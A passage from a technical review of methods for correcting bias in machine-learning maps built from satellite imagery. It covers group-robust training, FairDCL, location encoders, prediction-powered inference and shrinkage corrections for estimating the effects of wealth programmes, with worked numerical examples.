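The method greatly improves accuracy in the worst group and lowers average accuracy by one to four points. However, none of these tasks involves maps or administrative labels, and the developer must name the cue and record it for every training example.

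With a landslide register, the groups could be recorded and unrecorded places, each split into those near roads and those far from them. A model that relied on road distance would do badly on recorded landslides far from roads, so training would push it towards other inputs such as steepness, even if roads did cause some landslides.

The method also treats the label as correct within each group. In the road example, 900 of the 9,900 remote places without a record had an event, and training would still reward the model for predicting that they are stable. If officials everywhere overlook landslides in forests, the model can learn in all four groups that forests are safe. Its worst-group score would then count these wrong predictions as correct, because the test labels also omit landslides in forests.

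### Suppressing urban-rural differences

Zhang and Chunara (2022), in *Mitigating Urban-Rural Disparities in Contrastive Representation Learning with Satellite Imagery*, remove information about settlement type before a model sees any labels for its final task. Their method, FairDCL, builds on contrastive learning, in which a network learns to recognise two altered versions of the same image as a pair. At several layers of the network, a small additional network estimates how much the image features reveal about whether the place is urban or rural. The main network then minimises

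L = L_contrastive + α Σ_i I(X_i; S)

where I(X_i; S) is the estimated information that layer i contains about settlement type S, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The researchers tested the features on land-cover mapping in three Chinese cities and in Slovenia. They scored the overlap between predicted and true land-cover areas, with 1 meaning a perfect match, and measured the gap between urban and rural scores as a share of the lower score.

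| Dataset | Gap, ordinary | Gap, FairDCL | Worse group's score, ordinary | Worse group's score, FairDCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese cities | 0.165 | 0.127 | 0.498 | 0.508 |
| Slovenia | 0.150 | 0.076 | 0.205 | 0.217 |

The gap shrank by about a quarter in China and by half in Slovenia, and overall scores did not fall. But the worse group gained only about 0.01 on the overlap scale. The method also needs an urban or rural label for every image used in this first stage of training.

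Suppressing settlement type makes sense for land cover, because a road should be labelled as a road in both town and countryside. But a national wealth map would lose legitimate evidence of wealth. Zhang and Chunara did not test wealth prediction. Also, if a wealth index undervalues rural possessions, removing urban-rural information from the images would not correct the labels.

### Adapting the model to location

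Location encoders do the reverse and give the model more information about where a place is. Crasto used them because the same visual feature can have different meanings in different parts of the world. The simplest encoder turns longitude φ and latitude θ into four numbers:

(sin φ, cos φ, sin θ, cos θ)

A method that uses this encoder raised the lower of the urban and rural correlations on the African wealth benchmark from 0.45 to 0.51. The standard errors are 0.02 and 0.04, so the gain is uncertain.

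Crasto also tested land-use classification in over 200 countries, scoring each method by its accuracy on the continent where it did worst. Ordinary training reached 47.6%, and adding the encoded coordinates as a plain input gave 47.5%. The method behind the wealth result, in which a second network adjusts the main model, reached 51.8%. Another method trains a separate output layer for each region and uses coordinates to weight the layers. It reached 53.8%, but its average accuracy was one point below that of ordinary training.

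These methods address real differences between regions. They could also make a recording shortcut worse, because coordinates indicate which office kept the records.

### Correcting an average with reference data

Sometimes users need only a total or an average from a map, such as the share of a forest that was cleared. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced as a general framework, combines a model's predictions for many places with correct labels for a few. For an average, the estimate is

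θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X_i) + (1/n) Σ (Y_j − f(X_j))

The first sum covers the predictions f for all N places. The second covers the n places in the labelled sample and adds the average error (the true value minus the prediction). If the model predicts that, on average, 0.05 of the forest was cleared, and the true share in the sample is 0.02 higher than predicted, the estimate is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07.

The 95% confidence interval is

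θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²_error/n + σ²_f/N)

where σ²_error is the variance of the errors and σ²_f that of the predictions. Suppose there are a million predictions and 500 labelled places, with standard deviations of 0.20 for the true values, 0.10 for the errors and 0.17 for the predictions. The interval is then 0.07 ± 0.009. The labelled places alone would give a margin of ±0.018, so the predictions are worth as much as quadrupling the sample. Treating the map as correct would give 0.05 ± 0.0003, which is very precise but wrong.

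Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 1,596 places in the Amazon with reliable deforestation labels. They used some of the labels and treated the rest as unknown. They needed 21 labels to detect any forest loss with the method and 35 without it. The confidence interval from the predictions alone did not contain the true value.

The method moves the estimate towards the rate given by the sample labels, even if those labels are wrong. In the road example, the model that uses both inputs predicts an event rate of 4.5%. If the developer takes the 400 sample labels from the register, the model's average error against them will be close to zero and the estimate will stay near 4.5%. If a better model correctly predicted 10%, the same procedure would subtract about 5.5 points and return the estimate to the register's incorrect rate. Only labels from a survey of the places themselves would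 bring the first model's estimate to about 10%.

A correct average also does not make the map correct. Adding 5.5 points everywhere does not change how the model ranks places, so its AUROC against the true events stays at 0.57. Adding 2 points near roads and 9 points far from them would raise the AUROC to 0.64. Like the urban-rural recalibration of wealth maps, this requires the developer to know which groups to separate. Even then, the model would predict 10.5% for steep remote ground, where the true rate is 15%, and 9.5% for flat remote ground, where the true rate is 5%.

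### Relationships between variables

Researchers often use maps to estimate how one variable changes with another, such as forest cover with elevation. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, apply the same idea to regression coefficients:

β̂ = β_map + (β_sample,true − β_sample,map)

One method corrects the estimate by fitting the regression three times, to the whole map, to the true values for a sample, and to the map's values for that same sample. The difference between the two sample estimates is an estimate of the map's bias. A tuned version of the method relies less on the map when the map is poor.

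In two US examples with known coefficients, one on house prices and one on forest cover, estimates from the map alone had errors from −18.9% to +64.3%. Across four examples, adding the map to the reference sample was equivalent to having 1.2 to 16.7 times as many reference labels, depending on the coefficient. In the Brazilian Amazon, the map alone showed a clear association between deforestation and distance to rivers, but the corrected interval included zero.

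A map with a high accuracy score can still have systematic errors that bias estimates made from it. In one simulation, systematic errors in a population map with an R² of 0.92 nearly doubled the estimated association between population and forest cover.

Lu and colleagues require a probability sample that was not used to train or tune the model. Reusing training locations could make the errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. The researchers don't account for spatial autocorrelation in their intervals, but they expect this to matter little in many applications.

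Field samples often overrepresent accessible places. *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (Shirota, 2026) shows that weighting by known selection probabilities gives an unbiased correction even if neighbouring places have similar errors. If those probabilities are unknown, a developer might model the map's errors as a smooth function of location. Any error this function misses can bias the estimate, and the standard error does not include that bias. Shirota also shows that a correction can get a map's average right and still give the wrong slope, for example when relating the mapped variable to elevation.

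### Shrinkage and policy effects

Shrinkage toward the mean makes poor places look less poor on wealth maps and weakens estimates of a policy's effect. It occurs because a model trained to minimise squared error predicts values closer to the average when images don't fully determine wealth. If a village has a wealth score of 80 but looks like thousands of villages that score around 70, predicting a value close to 70 gives the smallest expected error.

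Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe this as

Ŷ = kY + m + e

where Y is true wealth, Ŷ the prediction, k a shrinkage factor between 0 and 1, m a constant and e random error. Comparing places with and without a programme removes m, and the random errors average out if they are unrelated to the programme. What remains is k times the true effect. The researchers' models for Africa had an average k of 0.79, so a programme that raised wealth by 5 points would appear to raise it by about 4. These models had an R² of 0.74 to 0.76, which would count as good by the usual standard.

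Prediction-powered inference could correct this but would require new surveys for each programme. Pettersson and colleagues want one team to produce a wealth map that many others can use without new surveys, an idea they call "One Map, Many Trials". They propose two corrections. The linear one estimates k and m from survey places held out of training, then calculates (Ŷ − m)/k for every prediction. The other uses Tweedie's formula:

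Ỹ = (Ŷ + σ² s(Ŷ))/k

Here σ² is the variance of the random error, and s is the slope of the log density of the predictions. The slope is positive where predictions become more common as their value rises.

The researchers first simulated programmes with known effects between −2 and 2. They compared both corrections with three alternatives: uncorrected predictions, prediction-powered inference using new labels for 10% of places, and an earlier training method that penalises the largest average error among fifths of the wealth distribution. A slope of 1 means that estimated effects increase by the same amount as true effects.

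| Method | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected predictions | 0.535 | 0.48 |
| Penalty during training | 0.641 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.985 | 0.19 |
| Linear correction | 1.008 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie correction | 0.995 | 0.04 |

The simulation favours corrections that need no new labels. It generated each artificial image from the wealth outcome alone, so a programme could change the image only by changing wealth.

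The researchers then used about 69,000 clusters from African DHS surveys. For 29 combinations of a funder (the World Bank or China) and a type of aid, they compared wealth in districts with and without projects, once with survey values and once with predictions. The average discrepancy was 0.69 points for uncorrected predictions, 0.57 with the Tweedie correction and 0.73 for prediction-powered inference with 10% new labels. With more new labels, prediction-powered inference did better than the Tweedie correction.

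The improvement was uneven. For Chinese transport projects, the correction moved the prediction from 18.8 to 19.2 points, closer to the survey difference of 20.2. For Chinese industry and mining projects, it moved the prediction from 23.8 to 24.2, further from the survey's 21.3. Differences this large probably reflect where funders placed projects as well as what the projects achieved. The test therefore measures how well predictions reproduce survey comparisons, not how well they recover the effects of aid.

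The tests of the Tweedie correction, which set k to 1, also differ from the formula. The formula requires s to come from each group's own predictions, so s averages zero within the group. With k = 1, the correction would then leave the difference between the groups unchanged. The researchers report estimating s from the training data instead, so their proof does not cover the version they tested. The linear correction is easier to justify and did almost as well in the simulation.

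Both corrections avoid the need for new ground truth by assuming that errors measured on old survey data behave the same way in the new study and are unrelated to the programme. A shortcut can break this assumption. Suppose a road programme raises true wealth by 2 points, but the model adds another 3 because it associates roads with wealth. With k = 0.79, the uncorrected estimate is 0.79 × 2 + 3 ≈ 4.6 points. The linear correction divides this by 0.79 and gives 5.8, which is further from the true effect of 2.

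Pettersson and colleagues warn that their methods address only shrinkage and that users should not regard the corrected predictions as fully unbiased. They also treat the survey's wealth index as the truth, so any urban bias in the index would remain. To detect the extra 3 points in the road example, researchers would have to survey households in places with and without the new roads, using a measure of wealth that does not favour places with roads.
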